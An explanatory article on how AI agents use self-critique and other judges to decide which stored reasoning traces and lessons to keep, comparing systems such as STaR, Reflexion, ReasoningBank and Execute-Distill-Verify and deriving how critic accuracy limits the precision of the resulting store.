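# Self-critique as a filter on an agent's stored reasoning: benefits, reliability and the risk of keeping errors

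## What does it mean for an agent to filter its own reasoning before reusing it?

A self-critique filter lets an AI agent reuse a piece of its past reasoning only if the model that produced the reasoning approves it. Agents increasingly save what they write during one task to help with later ones. Some of this reasoning is wrong, and a saved error can mislead the agent each time it is reused. In ordinary use there is often no known correct answer to check the reasoning against, so many developers have the model judge its own reasoning before it is saved.

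### Agents, traces and trajectories

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text as input (the prompt) and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a database, and runs it repeatedly. The programmer Simon Willison's definition is "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". On each pass through the loop, the model writes some reasoning and names an action. The program carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the prompt. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a step limit.

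The reasoning trace is the text in which the model works through the problem before it answers or acts. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write it as a sequence of pairs,

$$\tau = \langle (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T) \rangle,$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it did. Many systems keep the reasoning too. The records that Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, work with hold the reasoning, action and observation of every turn, plus a single mark for whether the attempt succeeded.

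Suppose a shop gives an agent access to its order system, and an employee asks how much one customer spent in March. The agent opens the customer's orders page, which lists 20 orders, newest first, above the footer "Page 1 of 2". It adds up the five March orders on that page and reports 410 dollars. The second page has three more March orders, which bring the correct total to 655 dollars. The reasoning trace contains a sensible plan and a correct sum, while the trajectory also contains the orders page, including its footer. The model then judges the attempt a success and saves the rule "the orders page lists all orders" for next time.

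*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a memory system for agents, reports a similar mistake by a real agent. Asked for the date of a customer's first purchase on a shopping site, the agent looked only at a table of recent orders and answered with the most recent date. The agent had no memory, so it did not carry the mistake into later tasks.

### Lessons and the store

By default, a model carries nothing over from one task to another. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that rereads the same documentation every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The remedy is a store, a collection of saved material that the agent draws on later. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a very simple version: the agent writes notes to a file and reads them back when it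 needs them.

A store can hold whole trajectories, but these are long and full of irrelevant detail. Many systems therefore have a model extract lessons, which are short rules, strategies or skills. In ReasoningBank, each trajectory yields at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. GitHub (2026) gives an example from its Copilot coding assistant, a lesson that a version number must match in three parts of a codebase. The entry also includes the file and line of each occurrence and the reason the match matters. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also turns earlier sessions into memory files, which can include "known pitfalls", according to OpenAI's *Memories*.

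Only some of what an agent stores in memory needs this kind of judgement. *MemGuard* (2026) separates systems that store conversational facts from those that store task experience, whose correctness someone or something has to judge after the agent has acted. If a user says they write dates with the day first, the agent can record it. But "the orders page lists all orders" is a claim about how the shop's software works, and nobody told the agent it was true.

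Such a claim is an inference, and it can be wrong even when the attempt behind it succeeded. Lee and colleagues point out that a mark of success or failure applies to the whole trajectory and doesn't identify which actions caused the outcome, so whoever extracts a lesson has to guess. Suppose the customer in the example had placed only twelve orders. They would have fit on one page, the agent's total would have been right, and any competent judge would have marked the attempt a success, but the lesson would still have been false. A filter can therefore misjudge either the attempt or the lesson, and judging the attempt correctly does not show whether the lesson is true.

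### Two routes of reuse

Saved reasoning can influence later work through the prompt or through the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Luo and colleagues give a formula for an agent's choice of action that shows where each route enters:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t).$$

The agent draws its action $a_t$ from a policy $\pi$, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions. The policy depends on the weights $\theta$, and its inputs are the standing instructions $\mathcal{I}$, the current observation $o_t$ and whatever the agent has retrieved from its store, $m_t$. Retrieval changes $m_t$ but not the weights $\theta$, which change during training.

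To find lessons for a new task, ReasoningBank converts the task's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares that list with those of earlier tasks. It then pastes the lessons from the most similar task into the agent's instructions. GitHub's version is simpler and takes the most recent lessons for the relevant code repository. Neither version changes the model itself, so the model would behave as before without the pasted text.

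*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a typical training loop. The current model writes eight solutions to each practice problem, an acceptance rule picks which to keep, and further training on the kept solutions produces the next model, which starts the loop again. The acceptance rule in that paper has access to the right answers, but a rule can also rely on the model's own opinion. In one variant that *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) examines, the model answers yes or no to a prompt about whether a solution is "accurate and correct".

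An error that gets past the filter is easier to correct in a text store than in the model's weights. A person can open the store, read the sentence about the orders page and delete it. The agent may also disregard it, and the ReasoningBank prompt includes an instruction to discuss at each step whether to use each lesson. After training, there is no sentence to find. Du notes that memory in the weights is hard to audit, hard to delete from and expensive to update, and gives this as the reason most deployed agents keep their memory outside the model. Luo and colleagues describe hybrid systems that collect lessons as text and periodically train them into the model, so a false lesson that stays in the store long enough could also end up in the weights.

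### Judging an answer and judging what to keep

Much of the research on self-critique is about a different use, in which a model criticises its current answer to improve it. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside feedback. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) places Self-Refine and Reflexion in this line of work. Self-Refine alternates feedback and revision. Reflexion carries written feedback from one trial to the next, which makes that feedback a partial form of memory.

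Commercial products now offer both uses. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a grader that checks an agent's current output against a list of requirements and sends it back for another pass if something is missing. It also introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the agent's memory, which affects its work on future tasks.

The prompt for a verdict on what to keep can be very plain. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) prints one from its version of ReasoningBank. <br>

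The model receives the task and the trajectory and must return "success" or "failure" with a short rationale. *Routed Continual Learning* specifies that the model sees no hidden rewards or evaluator output. It therefore has only the information the agent had. In the orders example, that includes the footer but not the second page.

A wrong verdict can do more harm when the agent uses it to filter stored reasoning than when the agent uses it only to check an answer. If a critic approves the figure of 410 dollars and the agent stores nothing, one member of staff gets a wrong number. If the same approval also admits the lesson to the store, the agent may stop at the first page whenever a question concerns a customer with more than 20 orders. Du describes the loop behind this, in which the agent's decisions determine what it stores, and what it stores shapes its later decisions. An agent that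 wrongly concludes that some operation always fails will avoid it, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the belief.

An overly strict critic does more harm when revising answers than when filtering what the agent stores. During revision, rejecting a correct answer may lead the model to replace it with a wrong one. When the critic keeps a correct trace out of the store, the agent usually loses only the chance to reuse it, and a similar task may supply another trace later. This is a reason to apply a stricter standard to saving a trace than to giving an answer.

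### The range of judges

The critic need not be the model that did the work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three relationships between the model that solves a problem and the model that checks the solution. In self-verification, they are the same model. In intra-family verification, they are different models from the same series, such as a large and a small Llama 3 model. In cross-family verification, they come from different series. Lu and colleagues also put a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, in a different family from its post-trained version, which has been trained further for use, because the two often behave very differently.

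A trace can also be checked without relying on any model's reading of it, by running a test or tool and checking the result, or by comparing the trace's answer with a known one. External verification means a check by anyone or anything other than the model that wrote the trace, including another model or a person. The table applies the main options to the invented example, ordered from the least independent judge to the most.

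| Judge | Basis of the verdict | Orders example |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Its own reading of the trajectory | Approves 410 dollars |
| A sibling model | A reading by a model with similar training | May overlook the footer too |
| A model from another family | A reading by a model with different training | May notice the footer, but cannot see page 2 |
| A test or tool | The result of running a check | A query over all the orders returns 655 dollars |
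| A known answer | Comparison with a figure fixed beforehand | 410 does not match 655 |

Independence matters because a judge that shares the author's habits is likely to share its blind spots. Lu and colleagues raise the concern that models may be biased toward their own patterns of reasoning. But an independent judge can still be inaccurate, since a weak model from another family can be a poor judge and a badly written test can pass bad work. What the judge sees also matters. Anthropic gives its grader a separate context window, with its own prompt, so that the agent's reasoning does not influence the grade.

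### Four outcomes of a filter

Any filter that accepts or rejects traces has four possible outcomes, because each trace can be correct or wrong. The counts below are invented and describe 100 traces, 60 of them correct.

| | Filter admits | Filter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct trace** | True acceptance: 48 | False rejection: 12 |
| **Wrong trace** | False acceptance: 16 | True rejection: 24 |

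The true acceptance rate is the share of correct traces that the filter admits, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong traces that it admits, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Lu and colleagues call these by their standard statistical names, true positive rate and false positive rate. Precision is the share of admitted traces that are correct, here 48 of 64, or 75%.

The false acceptance rate differs from the share of the store that is wrong. This filter accepts 40% of the wrong traces, but 25% of what it admits is wrong, because the agent produced more correct traces than wrong ones. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), which studies filters on stored facts, calls the wrong share of the store the contamination rate and defines precision as one minus that rate. Precision is more useful to anyone relying on the store because it describes what the agent will draw on.

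The orders trace is a false acceptance. It would be a false rejection if the agent had opened both pages and reported 655 dollars, but the critic had marked the trace a failure. In a system that discards failures, the agent would only lose a good example. ReasoningBank also extracts lessons from attempts that the judge marks as failures, so the same error could produce a warning against a method that works.

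All four outcomes concern the trace as text, and the text may not show what actually produced the answer. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training* gives the example of a solution whose final answer, 45, is correct although one of its written steps gives 9 × 5 as 50. The answer does not follow from that step, so something other than the written arithmetic must have led to it. In the orders trace, the agent may have stopped at the first page because it assumed that there was no other, without ever writing the assumption down. A critic that checks each written sentence would then find no error.

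## How do systems decide which reasoning to keep?

Most systems that reuse an agent's reasoning run a version of the loop below. They differ mainly in which signal they use to judge the reasoning and in whether anyone checks a lesson after the model writes it.

```
store = empty
for each task:
    memory     = retrieve(store, task)
    trajectory = attempt(task, memory)
    verdict    = judge(task, trajectory)
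    lessons    = extract(task, trajectory, verdict)
    for each lesson in lessons:
        if admit(lesson, trajectory, verdict):
            add lesson to store
```

Systems that reuse reasoning through training need no retrieval step, and those that store whole traces have no extraction step. Some systems have no admission check and store every lesson the model extracts, including any false rule it draws from a successful attempt.

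### Known answers

The simplest method is to keep reasoning that reaches a known correct answer. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each practice question, then trained it on the traces that ended in the correct answer. They repeated the process with the trained model. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They left the hint out of the training data, so the trace read as if the model had found the answer unaided.

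This method uses external verification, not self-critique, and checks only the final answer in a trace. One of the datasets, CommonsenseQA, offers five choices per question, so a random guess passes one time in five, regardless of the reasoning before it. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that the method keeps poor traces when the chance of guessing right is high.

### Agreement between answers

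Without an answer key, a system can select reasoning by how often the model reaches the same answer. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had a 540-billion-parameter Google model write 32 traces for each question, then kept every trace that reached the most common answer. In one of their examples, a family orders a 10-dollar appetiser and four 20-dollar main courses, then tips 20%. Two traces arrive at 108 dollars. A third leaves out the appetiser and arrives at 96, so the filter drops it.

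The majority answer can be wrong, and the method does not check for this. Huang and colleagues argue that these errors do little harm. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they found that answers reached by more traces were more often correct. A wrong majority answer therefore tends to add fewer traces to the training data than a right one. Training on the kept traces raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 82.1%.

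Li and Qiu (2023), in *MoT*, short for Memory-of-Thought, used a similar signal for a text store. Their model, an early version of ChatGPT, worked through a set of questions in advance, several times each. The system kept one randomly chosen trace that led to the majority answer, but only if the answers were not too scattered. It measured scatter as entropy:

$$u = -\sum_{a} p(a) \log p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of traces that reach answer $a$, and the sum covers all the different answers. Entropy is zero when every trace agrees and rises as the answers spread out. If six of ten traces reach one answer and four reach another, the entropy is 0.67, using natural logarithms. If the other four each reach a different answer, it is 1.23, although the majority answer still has 60% of the traces. A threshold of 1 would keep a trace in the first case and reject it in the second. Li and Qiu found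 that when both filters discarded the same fraction of traces, those kept by entropy were slightly more accurate than those kept by the majority's share.

For each new question, the model chose four stored traces to use as worked examples. Its accuracy averaged 69.2% over ten datasets, compared with 65.5% when it used a fixed set of examples. Li and Qiu also tested a version that used known answers to remove wrong traces from the store, which reached 71.3%. On these datasets, filtering by agreement therefore raised accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 5.8 points when known answers were used.

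Agreement fails as a signal when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the shop's agent from the earlier example tried the March question ten times and stopped at the first page of orders each time, all ten attempts would report 410 dollars. The entropy would be zero, so the wrong answer would pass any threshold. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

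### Early agent memories

Agents act on their surroundings, so a judge can use the results of those actions as well as the final answer. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns from its failures on a single task. After each attempt, an evaluator decides whether the agent succeeded. If not, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. It keeps at most the last few reflections and stops once the evaluator passes an attempt.

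The evaluator varied with the task. For questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared the agent's answer with the known answer. For household tasks in a text game, they tried both a model's judgment and a simple rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same result, or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and ran its own code against them.

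Those tests worked much better on HumanEval than on MBPP, another set of Python problems. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised the success rate from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and Reflexion lowered the success rate from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues explain that the agent submits wrong code immediately if it passes the tests, but if correct code fails a faulty test, the agent may still recognize the fault and keep the code.

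The Reflexion paper also reports an experiment on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, in which the model had no tests and relied only on its own reflections. It solved 52%, compared with 60% without Reflexion and 68% with both tests and reflections. Without tests, the agent could not tell when its code was already correct and went on to damage it.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that carries its memory from one task to the next. The agent uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by writing small programs, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. A separate GPT-4 critic receives the task and the player's current state, including the inventory, and decides whether the program completed the task. If it did, the agent saves the program in a skill library, from which it later retrieves the five most relevant programs. If not, the critic suggests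 a fix. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to a different task.

This critic has better evidence than one that reads only the agent's reasoning, since it can check whether an item such as a shovel is in the inventory. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, self-verification was the most important of the three kinds of feedback, ahead of error messages and reports from the game. That result does not isolate its value as a filter on memory, because the agent also uses the critic's verdict to decide when to stop revising a program and take on a new task, and removing it disrupts both. A separate comparison tested the skill library on four unseen tasks. The agent succeeded almost as often without the library, but it needed between 26 and 36 rounds of prompting on average, compared with 18 to 21 with it.

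Web agents rarely get clear evidence of whether an attempt succeeded. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), the model extracts workflows, or routines that recur across past attempts, and adds them to its memory as it works through a stream of tasks. The workflows come only from attempts that a model judges successful, so the method needs no known answers. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compares these judgments with the official scoring of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. On the shopping tasks, 49.5% of the extractions with a Gemini model and 52.3% with a GPT model drew on attempts that had failed.

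A workflow from a failed attempt can still be sound, since the attempt may have gone wrong at a step outside the workflow, and a successful attempt can produce a poor workflow. For example, one stored workflow for finding a price range has the agent sort the products, go to the last page and report the range, without checking that sorting is available or that the last page is reachable.

### ReasoningBank

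ReasoningBank, the memory system from the previous section, also has a model judge its own attempts, but it keeps lessons from both successes and failures. It handles each task in four steps.

1. The system retrieves the lessons from the most similar earlier task, and the agent makes its attempt.
2. The same model labels the attempt a success or a failure. It sees the user's request, the actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply.
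3. The model extracts lessons, each with a title, description and content. After a success, its instructions are to work out why the attempt succeeded and summarise the strategy. After a failure, they are to find the cause and say how to prevent it.
4. The system adds the lessons to the store, along with the task and the original trajectory.

Besides asking for a verdict, the labelling prompt in step 2 warns the judge to check whether the agent did enough to support its answer. For example, if a user asks for a shop's most-searched items and the agent never sorts the list by number of searches, the judge should lean towards failure. An instruction like this could help a judge notice the footer "Page 1 of 2" in the orders example.

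Every attempt can contribute lessons, whether it is labeled a success or a failure, and Ouyang and colleagues add every lesson to the store without pruning, to keep the design simple. The label determines only which extraction prompt the model gets, so a wrong label makes the model explain why a failed attempt succeeded or why a successful one failed.

Ouyang and colleagues keep failures because they contain information that successes lack. In one of their cases, an agent's vague search returned a long list of mostly irrelevant products. The lessons were to write more precise searches and use the site's filters. In the orders example, a judge that detected the footer could draw a useful lesson from the failed attempt, which is to check for further pages before adding anything up. A store built only from successes might never contain this lesson, because an agent whose customers have few orders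 never runs into the problem.

Keeping failures helps only if the system treats them as failures. On WebArena's shopping tasks, adding them raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. The same change lowered Agent Workflow Memory's success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%, and that system has no separate way to learn from failures. The filter's judging and extraction steps took only about 7% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) that ReasoningBank used per task.

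An extended version of ReasoningBank has the agent attempt the same task several times, five in the main experiments. The model then compares all the attempts and extracts at most five lessons from their differences. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a way to find patterns that hold across attempts and drop spurious ones, so it works as a second filter. If the agent reports 410 dollars in four attempts at the March question, but opens the second page in the fifth and reports 655, the model has a reason to doubt the rule that the first page lists everything. If the agent stops at the first page in all five attempts, the comparison won't reveal the error. The attempts also come from one model with the same lessons in its prompt, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

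Systems can also do without known outcomes by looking for signs of trouble in the agent's own reasoning. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that uses a known outcome when there is one and otherwise infers it from signs such as a passage where the agent recognises an error. The system sorts lessons more finely than ReasoningBank does. A clean success yields a strategy, a failure that the agent recovered from yields advice on recovery, and a wasteful success yields a shortcut, such as emptying a shopping cart with one command instead of removing the items one by one. Each lesson is linked to its source trajectory, so a person can trace bad advice back to the attempt behind it. But an agent that never notices its mistake, like the one in the orders example that was confident throughout, leaves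 no sign for this system to find.

### Execute-Distill-Verify

All of these agent memories can store a false lesson even when the verdict on the attempt is right. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries it anyway and the payment fails. The agent correctly recognises the failure but blames the order of its steps, so it stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again. The paper calls this a Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes an error and then stores a lesson that endorses it.

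One proposed remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify, adds a check on the lesson itself. Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four trajectories, picks the best one and proposes one to three lessons. It ranks compliance with the task's rules above accuracy, and accuracy above efficiency. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and the lesson enters the store only if both approve. No model sees a reference answer.

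Reviewers keep a lesson only if it meets four criteria. It must be grounded, meaning that evidence in the trajectories supports it and any tool it names exists. It must be specific enough to state a concrete pattern or fact. It must be useful, meaning that it would change how the agent handles similar tasks. It must also not be redundant, so if two lessons overlap, reviewers keep only the more informative one. Reviewers reject lessons by default and may accept none. The prompt reads "Prefer accepting none rather than accepting mediocre memory".

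In the orders example, the lesson "the orders page lists all orders" is specific, would change later behaviour and is not redundant. Only the requirement for evidence could exclude it, and the footer gives a reason to do so. But for the customer with twelve orders, all on one page, nothing in the trajectory contradicts the lesson, and a careful reviewer could pass it on all four criteria. The reviewers read existing trajectories and do not rerun the task to test a lesson.

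This filter is only partly self-critique. The reviewers judge a lesson that another model wrote, but the evidence each one reviews includes its own attempts. Zhu and colleagues warn that a reviewer may hold on to the misconception that caused an error. The prompt also places stored lessons in the same field as the official rules, so a false lesson already in the store could influence the review of new ones.

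Zhu and colleagues measured the review step on its own by applying several selection rules to one fixed pool of candidate lessons from retail customer-service tasks. People had labelled 80% of the lessons correct and the rest incorrect.

| Selection rule | Precision | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Share of lessons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
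| Reviewer A alone | 90.0% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer B alone | 91.7% | 88.0% | 32.0% | 76.8% |
| Both must approve | 96.5% | 82.0% | 12.0% | 68.0% |
| Random choice of the same number | 80.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

Requiring both approvals cut the wrong share of the store from 20% to 3.5%, but it also removed 18% of the correct lessons. The random row rules out that the filter helps merely by keeping fewer lessons. The figures also suggest that the two reviewers' mistakes were mostly unrelated here. If they were completely unrelated, both reviewers would accept a wrong lesson 12.8% of the time (0.40 × 0.32), which is close to the observed 12%. Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of lessons in the pool, so readers cannot tell how much these rates would vary in another sample.

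Three people checked lessons in the finished stores for traps, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. The lessons came from retail tasks with at least one failed attempt. They found traps in 22% of lessons from direct self-reflection, in which a model draws lessons from a single attempt of its own and stores them unchecked. The rate was 16% for ReasoningBank, 11% for its multi-attempt version and 5% for Execute-Distill-Verify.

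The cleaner store came with better results on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which the agent must follow a company's rules. In the main experiment, the agent repeated the tasks that had supplied the lessons. Averaged over three industries, it completed 86.6% of them with Execute-Distill-Verify, 82.3% with multi-attempt ReasoningBank and 76.4% without memory. Tasks not used to build the store are a fairer test of whether lessons transfer. On those, Execute-Distill-Verify reached 85.1%, multi-attempt ReasoningBank 81.1% and direct self-reflection 76.5%, which is practically the same as having no memory. Execute-Distill-Verify also led on two other benchmarks, by smaller margins. On Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, its completion rate was about half a percentage point higher than that of multi-attempt ReasoningBank.

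Ablations, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system, suggest that the review step accounts for less than half of the gain. The figures below are for retail tasks that the agent revisited.

| Configuration | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 82.2% |
| Multi-attempt ReasoningBank | 86.0% |
| Multi-attempt ReasoningBank with review by two other models | 86.4% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify with one model in every role | 86.6% to 87.1% |
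| Execute-Distill-Verify without review | 87.1% |
| Full Execute-Distill-Verify | 88.6% |

The system gained 6.4 points over having no memory, and 4.9 of those points remained without the review. The version with one model in every role is the closest to a self-critique filter, and its best result is 1.5 points below the full system, the same loss as removing the review. Zhu and colleagues caution that this comparison is between whole workflows and does not isolate the effect of using different models. They do not report how much these scores vary across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may partly be chance. Building the store took 13.5% more tokens than multi-attempt ReasoningBank, but the agent then used 11.2% fewer when working with the finished store.

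A cleaner store may also let an agent use more lessons at once. In a supplementary test with a different model doing the tasks, the success rate rose from 86.0% with one retrieved lesson to 88.6% with three under Execute-Distill-Verify, but fell from 82.5% to 79.3% under ReasoningBank. Wrong advice may explain the fall, but so could irrelevant advice or the longer prompt.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the traps do harm. They selected unseen retail tasks for which the agent retrieved a confirmed trap, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. With the trap in place, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. Deleting the lesson lowered the error rate to 30% and raised completion to 55%. Correcting it instead lowered the error rate to 20% and raised completion to 65%. Evidently, the model makes some of these errors even without bad advice, and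 a corrected lesson helps prevent them. A filter that can only accept or reject lessons cannot provide this benefit.

### The filters compared

Each signal leaves part of the process unexamined, and its typical blind spot lies there.

| Signal | Thing judged | Needs known answers? | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with an answer key (STaR) | Final answer | Yes | Bad reasoning or a guess that reaches the right answer |
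| Majority answer or low entropy (Memory-of-Thought) | Agreement among final answers | No | A mistake the model makes consistently |
| Self-written tests (Reflexion) | Behaviour of a program | No | Cases the tests leave out |
| Critic with access to the game state (Voyager) | Result of running a program | No | A program that works now but fails in other situations |
| Model's verdict on its own attempt (ReasoningBank) | Whole trajectory | No | A failed attempt that looks complete, or a false lesson from a sound verdict |
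| Comparison of several attempts (multi-attempt ReasoningBank) | Differences between trajectories | No | A mistake common to all the attempts |
| Signs of trouble in the reasoning (IBM's system) | Reasoning trace | No, but uses them if available | An error the agent never noticed |
| Approval by two reviewers (Execute-Distill-Verify) | Extracted lesson | No | A false generalisation that no trajectory contradicts |

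## How accurate must the critic be for the filter to help?

A filter makes a store cleaner only if its critic accepts a larger share of the correct traces than of the wrong ones. This is a weak requirement. A critic can meet it and still leave mostly wrong traces in the store, because the outcome also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

### The precision formula

Let $p$ be the agent's success rate, $t$ the critic's true acceptance rate and $f$ its false acceptance rate. Of all the traces the agent writes, a share $pt$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong and accepted. Precision is therefore

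$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

For the earlier invented filter, with $p = 0.6$, $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, this gives 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.16), or 75%. The same relation is easier to read as odds, meaning the number of correct traces per wrong one:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that a trace is correct by $t/f$. In the example, the agent writes 1.5 correct traces for every wrong one and $t/f$ is 2, so the store has three correct traces for every wrong one. If $t$ equals $f$, the odds stay the same and the filter only makes the store smaller. If $t$ is below $f$, a larger share of the stored traces are wrong than with no filter.

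The filter multiplies the agent's starting odds of being correct, so the same critic leaves a larger share of errors in the store on harder tasks. The middle and last columns below both keep $t$ at 80%. The middle column sets $f$ at 40%, and the last gives the highest $f$ that would still make 95% of the store correct.

| Agent's success rate | Precision with this critic | Highest $f$ for 95% precision |
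|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% | 38% |
| 60% | 75.0% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 46.2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 0.5% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives figures that show the same effect in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the HumanEval programming problems. The benchmark's ordinary tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. The model succeeded 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% on hard ones. In the paper's calculation, the verifier accepts all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. By the precision formula, 96% of the accepted programs are then correct on easy problems and 37% on hard ones.

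Real critics rarely have the same $t$ and $f$ on every task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues. Rates measured over a mix of tasks can therefore give a poor forecast for any one kind of task.

### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the filter's precision minus the agent's success rate without the filter. In the running example, the gain is 75% minus 60%, or 15 percentage points. The gain is zero when $t$ equals $f$ and negative when $t$ is lower than $f$.

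Ranking critics by accuracy, the share of their verdicts that are right, can put a worse filter ahead of a better one. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts. A critic that approves everything is right 90% of the time, but its verifier gain is zero. Another critic accepts 80% of the correct traces and 10% of the wrong ones. It is right 81% of the time, but 72 of the 73 traces it accepts are correct. That is 98.6%, a gain of 8.6 points.

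Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts actual improvement. They paired 12 models in every combination and let each solver retry a problem until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten attempts. The gain they had calculated from a single round of verdicts tracked the measured improvement, more closely with ten attempts than with three. Models that solved more problems also judged their own solutions more accurately, but they did not gain more from doing so.

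### The Blocksworld counts

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports early counts from a test of a model judging its own plans. The task was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to reach a target arrangement. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and GPT-4 with a different prompt judged it and gave feedback for the next try. The loop stopped when the critic approved a plan or after 15 rounds. A plan-checking program then determined which of the 100 final plans were valid.

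| | Critic approved | Critic rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid plan** | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| **Invalid plan** | 38 | 7 | 45 |

The critic approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, a true acceptance rate of 98%, and 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a false acceptance rate of 84%. Of the 92 plans it approved, 54 were valid, so its precision was 59%. That is less than four points above the 55% of all final plans that were valid. The critic's accuracy was 61%, compared with 55% for approving every plan.

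The loop's design raised the 84% figure, because an invalid plan always counted if the critic approved it but was usually replaced by a new attempt, and left out of the count, if the critic rejected it. The loop ran for 3.48 rounds on average, so the critic judged about 348 plans and rejected about 256 of them. If nearly all the rejected plans were invalid, the critic's false acceptance rate per plan could have been as low as 13%. A store that took plans from this loop would still have received 92 plans, 38 of them invalid.

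GPT-4 solved 40% of the puzzles with a single attempt, 55% with self-critique and 88% when the mechanical checker replaced the critic. Valmeekam and colleagues note that the extra attempts alone may explain some of the rise from 40% to 55%.

These counts describe a 2023 model with a loose prompt, and later work did much better. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a perfect checker. The critic's prompt mattered a great deal. On larger puzzles, telling the critic only to reason through the plan raised success from 56.1% to 57.5%, while giving it the rules and telling it to check each action's preconditions and write out the resulting state raised success from 55.7%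 to 79.5%. False acceptances remained the most common error, and false rejections were very rare.

### The limit on retrying

Many agents retry until a critic approves, which seems to offer a way around a weak success rate. Iyengar derives how far this can go. If each attempt has a chance $s = pt + (1-p)f$ of being accepted, the chance of ending with an accepted correct answer within $N$ attempts is

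$$\text{success}_N = \text{precision} \times \left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

With the running example's values, success is 48% after one attempt, 65% after two and 72% after three. With further attempts it approaches 75%, the filter's precision, but cannot exceed it, because more attempts make the critic more likely to accept some answer without making an accepted answer more likely to be right.

When tasks vary in difficulty, accepted answers are less likely to be correct with each retry. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard, and accepted answers to hard tasks are more often wrong. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, with 58% of tasks easy and 42% hard, imply that 84% of programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% of those accepted on the second and 42% on the third. An agent that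 saves approved work should therefore trust a trace less if it was approved only after several attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from wrong programs. When accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even if computing is free. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they retried, because too many of their programs that passed the ordinary tests failed the larger set. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics. Further sampling left a persistent gap between automatic marking and marking by people, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

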